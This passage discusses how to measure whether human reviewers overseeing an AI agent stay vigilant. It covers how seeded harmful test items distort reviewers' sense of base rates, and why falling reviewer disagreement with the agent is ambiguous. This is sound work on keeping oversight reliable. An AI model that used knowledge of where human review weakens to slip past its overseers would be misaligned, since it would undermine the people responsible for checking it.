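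Seeded items can make reviewers look better than they are. If one real request in 1,000 is harmful, adding one test item to every 70 requests makes harmful requests seem about 15 times as common, and people find more of what they expect to see. A team that keeps testing after the experiment should therefore use fewer seeded items, although a reliable answer will take longer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests also tracking whether people disagree with the agent less often over time. This is easy to do, but disagreement would also fall if the agent improved, so a team that sees a fall should run the seeded test again before concluding that reviewers have become less careful.
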